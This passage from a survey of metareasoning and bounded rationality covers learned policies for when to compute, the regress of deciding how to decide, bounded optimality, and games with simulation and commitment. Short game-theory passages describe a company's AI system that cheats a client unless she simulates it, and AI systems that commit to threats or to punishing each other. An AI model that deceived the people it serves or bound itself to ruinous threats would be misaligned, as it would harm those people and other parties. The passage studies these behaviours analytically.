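| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Computing as much as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The best possible policy scored 0.660 on the first problem. A deep Q-network, which is a general-purpose learning program, scored 0.58 with more than five times as much practice as the learned policy. Most of the learned policy's advantage over the network seems to come from the formula, which leaves only a few numbers to learn. On the second problem, the researchers could calculate the best policy only for trees two or three steps deep, where the learned policy scored 98.4 percent as much. The blinkered policy needed changes before it could plan routes, because the reward for one step affects every route that includes it.

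They also simulated an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado seriously damages. The manager initially gives each city a 10 percent chance of serious damage, so evacuating is better without further information. A weather simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the chance to 5 percent, which makes the two choices equally good. A second such simulation lowers it to about 3.3 percent, which makes not evacuating better. The first simulation therefore has a myopic value of zero for every city, even though two together could prevent a needless evacuation.

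The learned policy led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. Choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds, while running one took between fifteen minutes and sixteen hours, so the time spent on metareasoning hardly mattered. However, an even split is a weak baseline, and Callaway and colleagues report no comparison with the blinkered policy for this problem. Their method also requires an exact model of how each computation will change the agent's credences, and calculating the value of perfect information exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

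### Policies that don't calculate values

More recent systems often learn when to compute without calculating these values. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a policy to choose repeatedly between reacting at once and making a short, medium or long plan. The reactions came from four neural networks trained to imitate a planner on only half of the tasks. The policy observed how uncertain these networks were about what to do, how far away the goal was, and what it had chosen before. Each action took one unit of time, and planning it in advance took another half unit. The table gives the average time to reach the goal.

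| Task | Learned policy | Best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes into place | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) |
| Getting through a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) |
| Moving freely around obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) |

The gain was large on two tasks and small on two others. Without the memory of recent observations, the average time for pushing boxes rose to 110.7, perhaps because the policy could no longer tell whether it was making progress. When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the policy planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. They conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long to plan. The planner also had a perfect model of the world, and the world did not change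 while it planned.

A myopic rule can be good enough if each computation gains less than the one before, and some systems learn such a rule. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a program that predicts the results of possible actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. Part of the network estimates how much the next refinement would help, and the program continues while this estimate is above a threshold. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that Hammar and colleagues derived a similar stopping threshold for systems that repeatedly revise their own answers, and that it doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

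### Thinking while the world moves

A metalevel decision problem assigns each computation a cost c, as if it were deducted from a budget while nothing else happened. A moving robot has no such budget, and the cost of its computing is whatever goes wrong in the meantime. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (Magnino, Marino et al., 2026) studies robots that work out their next plan while carrying out the current one. To get more time for computing, the robot has to commit to more steps of its current plan, and it can't respond to anything new during those steps. A trained policy chooses the number of steps each time, based on the robot's situation, its current plan and statistics about the last search. Training rewarded only how well the robot did its task, so the researchers didn't have to specify a cost for computing.

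In 300 simulated runs with moving obstacles, the learned policy reached the goal 98 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for planning with the best fixed number of steps. Without the statistics about its searches, the policy's success rate fell to 86 percent. When a robot had to merge into a lane, the policy first spent longer finding a safe route, then planned one step at a time while passing another robot. In another test, a simulated drone had to carry a weight on a cable to two targets in turn. The learned policy succeeded in 80 percent of trials, while planning with a fixed number of steps failed for every number tested.

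Adapting brought no gain on the third task, which was to push a T-shaped block into position. The policy learned to commit to eight steps every time, which was also the best fixed choice. Magnino and colleagues think this was because the robot's model of the task was exact and nothing disturbed the block, so the robot had little reason to look more often at some moments than at others.

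## The regress of deciding how to decide

A metalevel decision problem includes the time each computation takes but not the time the agent spends choosing which computation to do. Leaving out the second is sometimes a fair approximation, as it was for the emergency manager choosing weather simulations. But finding the best policy for a metalevel problem can be harder than making the original decision. An agent could reason about whether finding that policy is worth the time, but this reasoning would also take time, and so on without end.

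In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The lowest-level options are amounts of money. But the person could also deliberate first, perhaps with a spreadsheet or a rule of thumb, so a fuller description of the decision includes these procedures. They could also think about which procedure to use, and the different ways of doing that form another level of options. Each level adds options that the one below left out, but omits the ways of choosing among its own.

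The regress raises several questions, and an answer to one may not help with the others. An economist who wants to predict the person's choice needs to know whether any description of the decision is complete. A philosopher may ask what makes it rational to stop at some level and act. Anyone who builds a reasoning program needs to know how much computation metareasoning will take.

### Lipman's sequence of options

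Economists had begun to explain imperfect choices by supposing that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. Lipman took up an apparent inconsistency in this explanation, which is that if finding the best act is too hard for someone, finding the best procedure may be too hard as well.

Lipman starts with the available acts and the agent's uncertainty about how good they are. Each round then adds two things to the description:

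1. Every procedure the agent could use to reduce the uncertainty described so far, by doing some computations and choosing an act in light of the results.
2. The agent's uncertainty about these new procedures, such as how hard they are or whether its calculator can carry them out.

The next round adds ways of reducing that new uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that another round would leave unchanged. The description would then include the agent's uncertainty about every option and every way it could reduce that uncertainty.

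Rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on may never reach a fixed point, even if they continue forever. An agent could run a computation from round 1, then one that first became available in round 2, then one that first became available in round 3, and so on. The rounds together include every computation in this procedure, but no single round contains all of them, so no round adds the procedure itself. Limiting the number of steps doesn't always help. If the first computation can output any whole number n, the agent could respond to each n with a computation that first became available in round n. This procedure has only two steps, but no numbered round contains it either.

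Lipman therefore continues past the numbered rounds using ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. After 1, 2, 3, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Round ω collects everything from the numbered rounds, and round ω + 1 adds the procedures missing from them. Lipman proves that the sequence reaches a fixed point if it goes on long enough.

The reason is easiest to see in a special case. Suppose every computation's result is a finite string of letters, and each computation concerns uncertainty from only finitely many rounds. A procedure can then use at most countably many computations, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ordinal with uncountably many ordinals before it comes later than some upper bound of any countable collection of those earlier ordinals. All the computations in a procedure were therefore available by some earlier round, and the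 next round added the procedure, so nothing is left to add when the sequence reaches this ordinal.

Lipman's proof has to limit how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about in one computation, though the limit can be a very large infinite number. If the agent could ask any yes-or-no question about the possible states, there would always be more questions than states. Three states, for example, allow eight questions, one for each set of states in which the answer is "yes". Each question gives the agent another procedure to be uncertain about, so the states could never cover all its uncertainty.

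The numbered rounds are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and can concern at most a fixed, finite number of aspects, and if the agent can do only a limited number of computations. A real agent with a finite memory and a deadline seems to meet these conditions, so the transfinite rounds matter mostly for models that leave out such limits.

### What the fixed point proves

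The economist, not the agent, works through these rounds to describe the agent's situation, and then assumes that the agent takes the option it perceives as best. Lipman argues that no other assumption makes sense once the description is complete, because nothing would explain why an agent saw one option as best but took another.

This removes the apparent inconsistency, but it doesn't show that anyone chooses procedures well. An agent might wrongly believe that a five-minute calculation would take a week, and so never start it, while still choosing the option it believes is best. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve all the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

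The proof also doesn't help an economist discover how a particular agent perceives its options. Lipman takes these perceptions as given, and they can depend on details that a standard description leaves out. He imagines an agent with a list of 45,000 strategies, in which the second is better than the first whatever happens. The agent will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy were listed 20,000th instead, the agent would be more likely to use the first, although its options would be the same.

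Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had examined the regress in 1988, as a logical objection to the idea that people optimize. Lipman, who discovered their paper after finishing his own, says their approach and conclusions are quite different from his. Mongin later studied whether rational choices at higher and higher levels all eventually lead to the same act. According to Thorstad, Mongin found in 2000 that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act in every state of the world. A saver who deliberated this way would set aside $5,000 whatever they learned about their pension. So even if a complete description of a decision exists, a sensible way of deliberating may not satisfy the conditions linking one level to the next.

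### What makes it rational to stop

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin asks what would make it rational to stop moving to higher levels of decision, as people do in daily life. If a further decision to stop were always what made stopping rational, that decision would need its own justification.

On Lin's account, an agent can justifiably stop deliberating about how to decide once further deliberation is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts. The agent doesn't have to show that stopping is best. Lin connects this to the theory of adaptive rationality, which judges a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where the agent uses it. For example, a driver who brakes at once when a child runs into the road hasn't considered how to decide, but the habit is a good one for anyone who drives near children.

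Whether an agent is justified in acting without thinking first depends largely on what counts as obvious. In Cherniak's example, a man uses a match to look into a gasoline tank and doesn't see that he should think first. He is justified if all that matters is what is obvious to him, but not if the test is how well his habits suit an environment that contains gasoline. The second test gives the more sensible result, but an agent can fail it without having any way to tell.

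### A hotel room and a rule of thumb

Thorstad connects the regress to another puzzle, that a sensible way of deciding can lead to a foolish act. Someone needs a hotel room for a conference and decides by satisficing, setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. The room must cost less than $150, be within five miles, have at least three stars and include breakfast. The person turns down an excellent $100 room with a good rewards program because it is six miles away, and books a barely acceptable one for almost $150. They would probably change their mind if someone pointed this out. But comparing every room in full would have taken a long time, and satisficing usually works well.

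In 1921 the economist Frank Knight concluded from such cases that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad considers three ways to avoid this paradox, each of which also suggests a response to the regress.

One approach is to judge an act's rationality by the procedure that led to it. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, held that behavior is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the booking is rational because satisficing was a rational way to choose. One can extend this view to decisions about how to decide by finding the best option at Lipman's fixed point and counting whatever follows from it as rational.

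Thorstad objects that this forces the same verdict at every level, and tests it with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many intelligent people answer 10 cents, apparently because they treat "$1 more than the ball" as "$1".

These people have reasoned badly about the ball, but Thorstad thinks they may have managed their reasoning well. Suppose someone's quick answers to problems that look like this are right 95 percent of the time, a wrong answer costs $1 and a careful check costs 10 cents. Trusting the quick answer loses 5 cents on average, less than the check costs, so the person should usually trust it and will sometimes be wrong as a result. If managing reasoning rationally made its results rational, their answer of "10 cents" would be rational, which is hard to accept.

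Thorstad's evidence that people manage their reasoning well on this puzzle is suggestive. They take longer over it, and feel less sure of their answers, than over similar puzzles in which the quick answer is right. They also tend not to make the mistake when the puzzle uses different numbers. But adding the two prices takes only a few seconds and would show that a 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20. Someone who feels doubtful and still skips this check may be managing their reasoning badly.

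Another way out of the paradox is to count an act as rational if it is good enough. The hotel booking is then rational because the room was acceptable. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a view of this kind. Jon Elster applied the idea to the regress, proposing that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice.

Thorstad replies that satisficing doesn't avoid the regress, because the agent still has to set a standard and choose the order in which to look at the options, and it can deliberate about both. Satisficing also permits waste. Slote imagines a homeowner who asks for a satisfactory price although a higher one would bring no extra risk or delay. Turning down the extra money seems irrational, since the owner could at least give it to charity.

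The puzzle about the ball is a problem for this view too. People who learn the right answer withdraw "10 cents" rather than defend it as good enough. A defender of the view could agree that a wrong answer isn't good enough, but then good management of reasoning would again have led to an irrational belief, so lowering the standard wouldn't have removed the paradox.

### Judging each level separately

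Thorstad proposes judging each level directly and by the highest standard. Booking a room is rational only if no other room has higher expected utility. Satisficing is rational only if no other way of choosing has higher expected utility, counting the effort of choosing. The person in the example therefore chose rationally but booked the wrong room, just as someone can manage their reasoning well and still be wrong about the ball. Thorstad adds that philosophers should pay at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they do.

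This approach breaks the regress into separate problems. How much to save, how to decide on an amount and how to choose a way of deciding each have their own best answer, so the agent doesn't need a single solution to all of them. Thorstad thinks people probably face only the first few levels, because they can't control their thinking at higher ones. If a higher-level problem does arise, the best answer may be to do nothing, since any deliberation at the twelfth level, for example, would take more effort than its benefits could justify. People may also manage their reasoning largely by noticing feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right, which takes little effort.

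A first difficulty is that an agent often can't meet the standard at every level. A shopper who compared every room would have found the best one, but only by an irrational procedure. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens a set of responses to Thorstad's later book, *Inquiry under Bounds*. In one response, Jeremy Shipley points out that views of this type will often lead to such conflicts. He suggests that whether this is a flaw depends on whether one expects a theory to resolve dilemmas or reveal them.

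The verdicts also depend on which credences determine expected utility. In the book, Thorstad judges reasons by the agent's total evidence. Savage's bettor, who names a digit of π without computing it, already has information that entails the right digit. If evidence supports everything it entails, naming any other digit is irrational, even though it was rational not to compute, and logical omniscience returns as a standard for acts. If evidence supports only what the bettor has worked out, all ten digits are equally good choices, but the theory then needs an account of credences about unfinished reasoning.

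Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's standard is too demanding to show that people's shortcuts are usually rational. A shortcut may give a fairly accurate answer with little effort, but if the welfare of every sentient creature counts, the agent should probably have been investigating how to do more good. By the same standard, reading celebrity gossip would nearly always be irrational. Quanbeck suggests recognizing several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be epistemically rational even when the agent had better things to do.

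Thorstad answers that any theory that requires the best option is hard to comply with, and that people can often find good options even when they can't find the best. He also suggests that rationality might come in degrees. This helps, but it makes his view more like Slote's, since choosing an acceptable hotel room would then be fairly rational. He thinks Quanbeck's proposal would make the demands worse, because a separate epistemic rationality might require everyone to live like the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read while brushing his teeth.

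Separate levels explain how stopping can be rational without a further decision to stop. Stopping is rational if it is in fact the best option at that level, whether or not the agent has worked this out. But like the standard theory of choice, this account ranks the agent's options without giving the agent a method for finding the best one.

### The cost of metareasoning

A program has to use some method, and its designer has to decide how much time that method gets. Eric Horvitz and John Breese studied this in 1990 as a problem of dividing limited time between planning a computation and carrying it out.

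Suppose a program has T seconds. If it does no planning, it completes one unit of work a second, and each second of planning raises this speed by 0.05 units. After m seconds of planning, it can complete

(T − m) × (1 + m/20)

units of work. With 100 seconds, the best division is to plan for 40 and work for 60, which completes 180 units instead of 100. With 20 seconds or less, the program should start work at once. But calculating the best division takes time as well. A designer can avoid most of this cost by working out the division for a whole class of problems beforehand and giving the program a simple rule.

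*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, examines how hard it is to find the best policy when the world changes while the agent thinks. In one example, a Mars rover is planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the rover can either think for a moment longer or act on its current plan. Thinking uses power and gives the storm time to get closer.

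The best choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the planning program has got. To find it, one can run the planner to the end, record every internal state it passes through, and pair each one with every state of the world to form a new problem. If the world has 1,000 states and the planner passes through a million, the new problem has a billion states. Lin and colleagues prove that it can be solved in time polynomial in the planner's running time. They also prove that it is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and using many processors at once probably can't speed it up dramatically.

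Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" despite the polynomial limit. It takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem, so the rover would have to divide its time between metareasoning and planning, and deciding on that division would restart the regress. Running the planner to the end might also solve the original problem, in which case metareasoning would save nothing. If the rover doesn't know in advance how its planner will behave, it has to learn this, which is harder still.

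One approximation is a myopic policy, which predicts how much one more step of planning would help. It bases this prediction on the planner's upper and lower bounds on the expected cost of reaching the goal, and it needs no training on earlier problems. In simulations, the method did best on problems where good metareasoning could help most.

The stakes of a decision also limit the total value of the higher levels. Suppose perfect information would improve a decision by $10, and a simple rule for choosing computations already gains $9 after costs. Any better way of choosing computations, including any deliberation about how to choose them, can add at most $1. Building many levels is therefore rarely worthwhile for a single small decision, though it might be for a rule that a program will use a million times.

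### Evaluating whole programs

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the program as a whole, without requiring each of its computations to be the best available. A program has bounded optimality if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. In symbols, it is

l* = argmaxₗ V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running l on M in environment E. "Argmax" means the program for which this value is highest. The machine's speed affects the value directly, because a slow program acts late.

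Suppose 90 percent of the cases a machine faces are easy and the rest are hard. The right act is worth 10 points and a wrong one 0. Acting at once works only in the easy cases, while thinking always finds the right act but subtracts 2 points.

| Program | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 9.0 |
| Always think | 8.0 |
| Check whether the case is hard (cost 0.5), and think only if it is | 9.3 |

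The best of these programs does some metareasoning. If the check subtracted 1 instead of 0.5, that program would average only 8.8, and acting at once would be best. So the number of levels is just another feature of the program. The regress doesn't arise within the program, because running it doesn't require justifying its design.

A bounded optimal program can still act badly in a particular case. The program that acts at once gets every hard case wrong, but any program that did better on those cases would lose more on the others. One can accept this and still call the individual acts mistakes, as Thorstad does with the hotel booking.

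The designer now faces the difficulty, having to know the environment and search an enormous number of programs. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in every sufficiently complex environment.

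This standard makes some design problems manageable. Suppose a program must answer before an unknown deadline, and the designer has a good procedure for each known deadline. The program can run the procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seconds and so on, in order, and keep the latest answer. If the deadline comes after 15 seconds, a machine four times as fast has done 60 seconds' worth of the original machine's work. The first five procedures take 31 seconds in total, so the faster machine has an answer from the 16-second procedure. A factor of four is also enough for any longer deadline, but that is a large speedup to need when only the original machine is available.

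### Learning what to compute

An agent could instead learn from experience how to use its computing time, as the policies trained on metalevel problems do. Vanessa Kosoy proposes a way to do this called Turing reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Kosoy gives such an agent access to a computer, so that starting a program is one of its actions and the program's output is one of its observations.

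Icard's scientist could learn in this way which simulations forecast ice reliably, and when a forecast is worth waiting for. The agent doesn't need a separate theory of computation, because it learns about programs the same way it learns about the rest of the world. It can also run a program that selects other programs, and so add levels of metareasoning if they prove useful.

But the agent needs some rule for learning and choosing from the start, and it can't select that rule by the same method. Abram Demski has pointed out that any real agent has a top level it doesn't examine. Kosoy's agent might run a program that evaluates its learning rule and recommends a better one, but the old rule would still determine whether the agent ran that program and followed its recommendation. If the agent switched, the new rule would then operate unexamined.

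## When others respond to how much one thinks

The formula for the value of a computation counts only how thinking may improve the agent's decision and the resources it uses. A lone agent therefore can't expect to lose by thinking if it uses no resources. But other agents may observe or predict how much someone thinks and change their behavior in response, which can leave the thinker worse off even when thinking uses no resources.

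### Free thinking and the lone agent

Whatever result r its thinking produces, a lone agent can still take a*, the act that looks best now. With Icard's condition, this gives

Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ EU(a given r) ≥ Σᵣ P(r) × EU(a* given r) = EU(a*).

Good proved in 1967 that making an observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility, if observing uses no resources. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, names an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners of this proof. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the result also covers an agent that observes nothing and only thinks. The result holds only if finding something out doesn't change what the acts would achieve. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

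The proof also assumes that the agent learns nothing from its own decision to investigate. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white box. Before choosing, you may look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that you would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that you wouldn't. The other box is empty, and you give each prediction a credence of 0.5. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that she predicted you would, so you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by the credences you had before looking. So you should choose without looking, even though looking is free. The example would also work if you did a sum instead of looking out of the window.

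This calculation uses causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause and treats the contents of the boxes as already settled.

Thinking can also go on forever. In one of Skyrms's examples, a demon who predicts choices well has put $1,000 in box A if she predicted that you would take B, and $1,100 in B if she predicted A. The more you lean toward one box, the better the other looks. She will boil you in oil if you choose at random. If you might never settle and so get nothing, you may do better to take a box at once, even if each round of thought takes no time or effort.

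### Simulating another player

If an agent is a program, another player may be able to run a copy of it to find out what it will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyze games in which one player can give up some payoff to do this. In one of these games, the player who can simulate would prefer not to have that ability. The table lists the simulator's payoff first, then the other player's.

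| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by playing left whatever the simulator plays, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. This changes if the other player knows that the simulator will find out their move and respond to it. They would then get 1 from playing left, because the simulator would play down, and 2 from playing right, because the simulator would play up. They therefore play right, and the simulator's payoff falls to 1.

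Simulation can also help both sides. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the system cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each, but if it cheats, the company takes the full $150,000, including the profit. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to cheat, so she declines. But suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and find out whether it will cheat.

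The game then has a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The system cheats 7 percent of the time. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 when it cheats, so simulating is worth $7,000 to her on average, exactly what it costs. She simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the system blindly. This leaves the company indifferent between cooperating for $25,000 and cheating for a one-in-six chance of $150,000. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

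The resources needed for simulation affect how often the company's system cheats, but not how often Alice simulates it. If simulation took half the resources, the system would cheat half as often. There is still an equilibrium in which Alice walks away without simulating. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some other games, simulation harms both players.

### Charging for computation or limiting it

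*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes two ways of modeling bounded players. In 1985 Abraham Neyman limited which machines players could use. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein let players choose their machines but lowered their payoffs for choosing more complicated ones.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, which are its only memory. Each input can move it to another state, and its state determines what it does. Andrea Wilson worked out the best automaton of a given size for judging which of two hypotheses is true from a long series of signals. Its states form a line from confidence in one hypothesis to confidence in the other. It responds only to the strongest signal for each side, and once it reaches an end of the line it seldom leaves. Two such automata that start one step apart can therefore receive the same signals and finish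 at opposite ends, if the early signals push only one of them to an end. The order of the signals wouldn't matter to an agent with unlimited memory, because it would count them.

An automaton can do well with only a few states. Halpern and colleagues considered a world that switches between good and bad with probability 0.001 each round. A risky act yields 1 when the world is good and −1 when it is bad, and gives a signal about which it is. A safe act yields 0 and gives no signal. An agent that always knew whether the world was good or bad would average 0.5. A simple five-state automaton averaged more than 0.4, and a two-state one more than 0.15.

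Rubinstein's approach is more flexible. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) lets each player choose a general-purpose program and subtracts from the player's payoff an amount that can depend on the program's running time, memory or length. The two approaches overlap, since subtracting a suitable amount for each state would lead a player to choose an automaton of a particular size.

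Their simplest example has one player, who has to say whether a random odd number of about 30 digits is prime. A right answer is worth 2, a wrong one −1,000, and declining to answer 1. Giving a fixed answer is free, but any program that tests the number runs long enough to lose 2. About one such number in 35 is prime, which gives these averages:

| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Test the number and answer correctly | 0 |
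| Always answer "not prime" | about −27 |
| Always answer "prime" | about −971 |
| Always decline | 1 |

The player should decline, even though for any particular number one of the two fixed answers is worth 2 and takes no computing. In standard game theory, a strategy that is best on average is also best given each piece of private information a player might receive. That isn't true here because the player can see the number without knowing whether it is prime. Like Lipman, Halpern and colleagues represent this ignorance with logically impossible states, including states in which a composite number is prime.

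### When randomness has a price

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the only equilibrium of the ordinary game is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass change the game by subtracting 1 from a player's payoff if the player's program always makes the same move, and 2 if it chooses at random.

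If both players choose each move with equal probability, each averages −2. Either could switch to always playing rock, which still wins as often as it loses, and get −1. A random strategy's average payoff before the charge can't exceed that of the best single move it includes, so a player can always gain at least 1 by just making that move. Neither player can be randomizing in an equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one could win by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

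The problem remains even if short computations carry no penalty. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it can't produce exactly one-third. But it can come very close, so there are strategies from which neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomizing carries no penalty and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs.

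How random a player needs to be depends on how hard the opponent will look for patterns. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be random. Halpern and Pass suggest that this can be an equilibrium if randomizing well takes effort and concentration. Finding the pattern also takes effort, and a receiver won't look for it if the effort outweighs the gain.

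### Cooperation between players who don't count

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 |
| Defect | 5 | −3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In theory, repeating the game for a known number of rounds doesn't lead to cooperation. Both players should defect in the last round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before. They should therefore defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway.

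A small penalty for using memory can make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose both players use tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A program that receives that move as input needs no memory to do this. The only profitable change is to defect in the last round, which gains 2, but a program needs memory to count the rounds and identify the last one.

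If future payoffs count for less, the gain at the end of a long game is tiny. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff in round m counts δᵐ times its face value. For a game of N rounds, with N greater than 2 and δ between 0.5 and 1, tit for tat is an equilibrium if the charge for using memory is at least

2δᴺ.

With δ = 0.9, a charge of 0.25 is enough for any game of 20 rounds or more. Defecting before the last round gains 2 but loses at least 6 in the next round, when the other player retaliates. A program without memory could defect at random, but it would be at least as likely to defect in an earlier round as to wait until the last.

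If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which that player uses tit for tat and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects. Neyman had also obtained cooperation by limiting the size of the players' automata, but the strategies in his equilibria are complicated and need large automata, because players must remember a series of random moves. Halpern and Pass reasonably doubt that such strategies explain why people cooperate.

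Halpern and Pass's explanation depends on whether counting rounds takes people real effort. A high enough penalty on every alternative can make almost any strategy an equilibrium, so the model explains little without separate evidence about the penalty. They propose testing this by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether cooperation falls. The model also assumes that players know the penalty for running each program and can find the best one without effort.

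### Commitment races

The players in these models settle on their programs without seeing each other's. An agent that can learn about the other side may gain by fixing its behavior before it does. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents to make bad commitments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some agents choose acts only for their expected consequences. They give in to a credible threat when resisting would leave them worse off, however unfair the threat was.
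2. Such agents can learn about one another's commitments, sometimes just by thinking about what the other would do.
3. An agent that commits before learning of the other's commitment can therefore make the other give in, while an agent that learns first may have to give in itself.
4. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully about the other.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make commitments that are disastrous together.

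An agent can commit years after another and still be first in the sense that matters, if it hasn't yet learned or worked out what the other did.

The game of Chicken shows the danger of committing without looking. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can throw out the steering wheel so that they can't swerve. Suppose winning is worth 1, giving way −1 and crashing −10, and both drivers get 0 if neither commits. A driver who believes there is a probability p that the other has already committed can look first and give way if necessary, which is worth −p. Committing without looking is worth (1 − p) − 10p, which is better whenever p is below 0.1. If both drivers put p at 0.05, both throw out their steering wheels and crash.

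Commitments that seem fair can also clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 units of fuel, and A can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 33⅓ and B 66⅔. If each insists on the solution that favors it, their demands add up to 116⅔ units, and each punishes the other for bullying.

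### Ways out of the race

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not protect agents from this, because the pressure to commit early applies before they have done the thinking that would show them the danger. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but by changing its own code, a program might bind itself more firmly than a person can. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. The argument is weakest where prediction is difficult, because a commitment that nobody learns of can't make anyone give way. Like the tennis receiver, an agent may find that predicting another takes more effort than it is worth.

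Agents might also make their commitments conditional. In a prisoner's dilemma, promising to cooperate whatever happens invites the other player to defect. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that mutual cooperation can be stable if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same commitment. This requires the players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and they may write their commitments in incompatible ways.

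Another reply is that an agent can decide updatelessly, following the policy that was best by its earlier credences even after it learns more. Suppose a reliable predictor will pay you $1,000 if a remote digit of π is even, but only if she predicts that you would pay her $100 if it were odd. If you give each case a credence of 0.5, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An agent that works out the digit and then does whatever is best given the result never pays, so it never receives the $1,000. An updateless agent can work out the digit without lowering its expected payoff, because the result doesn't change its policy.

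In the same way, an updateless driver could learn that the other had committed and still refuse to give way. This driver has no reason to avoid information, so the reply removes one motive for not thinking. But the driver's earlier credences still have to be good enough for choosing a policy. Two updateless drivers who each started with p = 0.05 could both adopt a policy of never swerving, and what they learned later wouldn't stop them. If they let later information change their policy, they would again be open to pressure from whoever committed first.

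*Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay from 2023, proposes a partial remedy for agents that made a commitment without having thought of some possibility. When they become aware of it, they revise their original credences to include it and ask whether the commitment still looks good under the revised credences. An AI system that had never considered the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could reconsider its policy of punishing anyone who asked for more than the Nash share. The remedy would help the drivers less, because they had thought of the crash but considered it unlikely.

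## How theorem provers and language models choose what to infer next

An automated theorem prover searches for proofs, and no other agent responds to how long it searches. It chooses inferences under a time limit, and each choice is an explicit step in the program. Researchers can therefore change the rule for choosing and count how many more theorems the program proves. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer also choose what to infer and when to stop, but they do this as they write, which makes their choices harder to observe.

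### The given-clause loop

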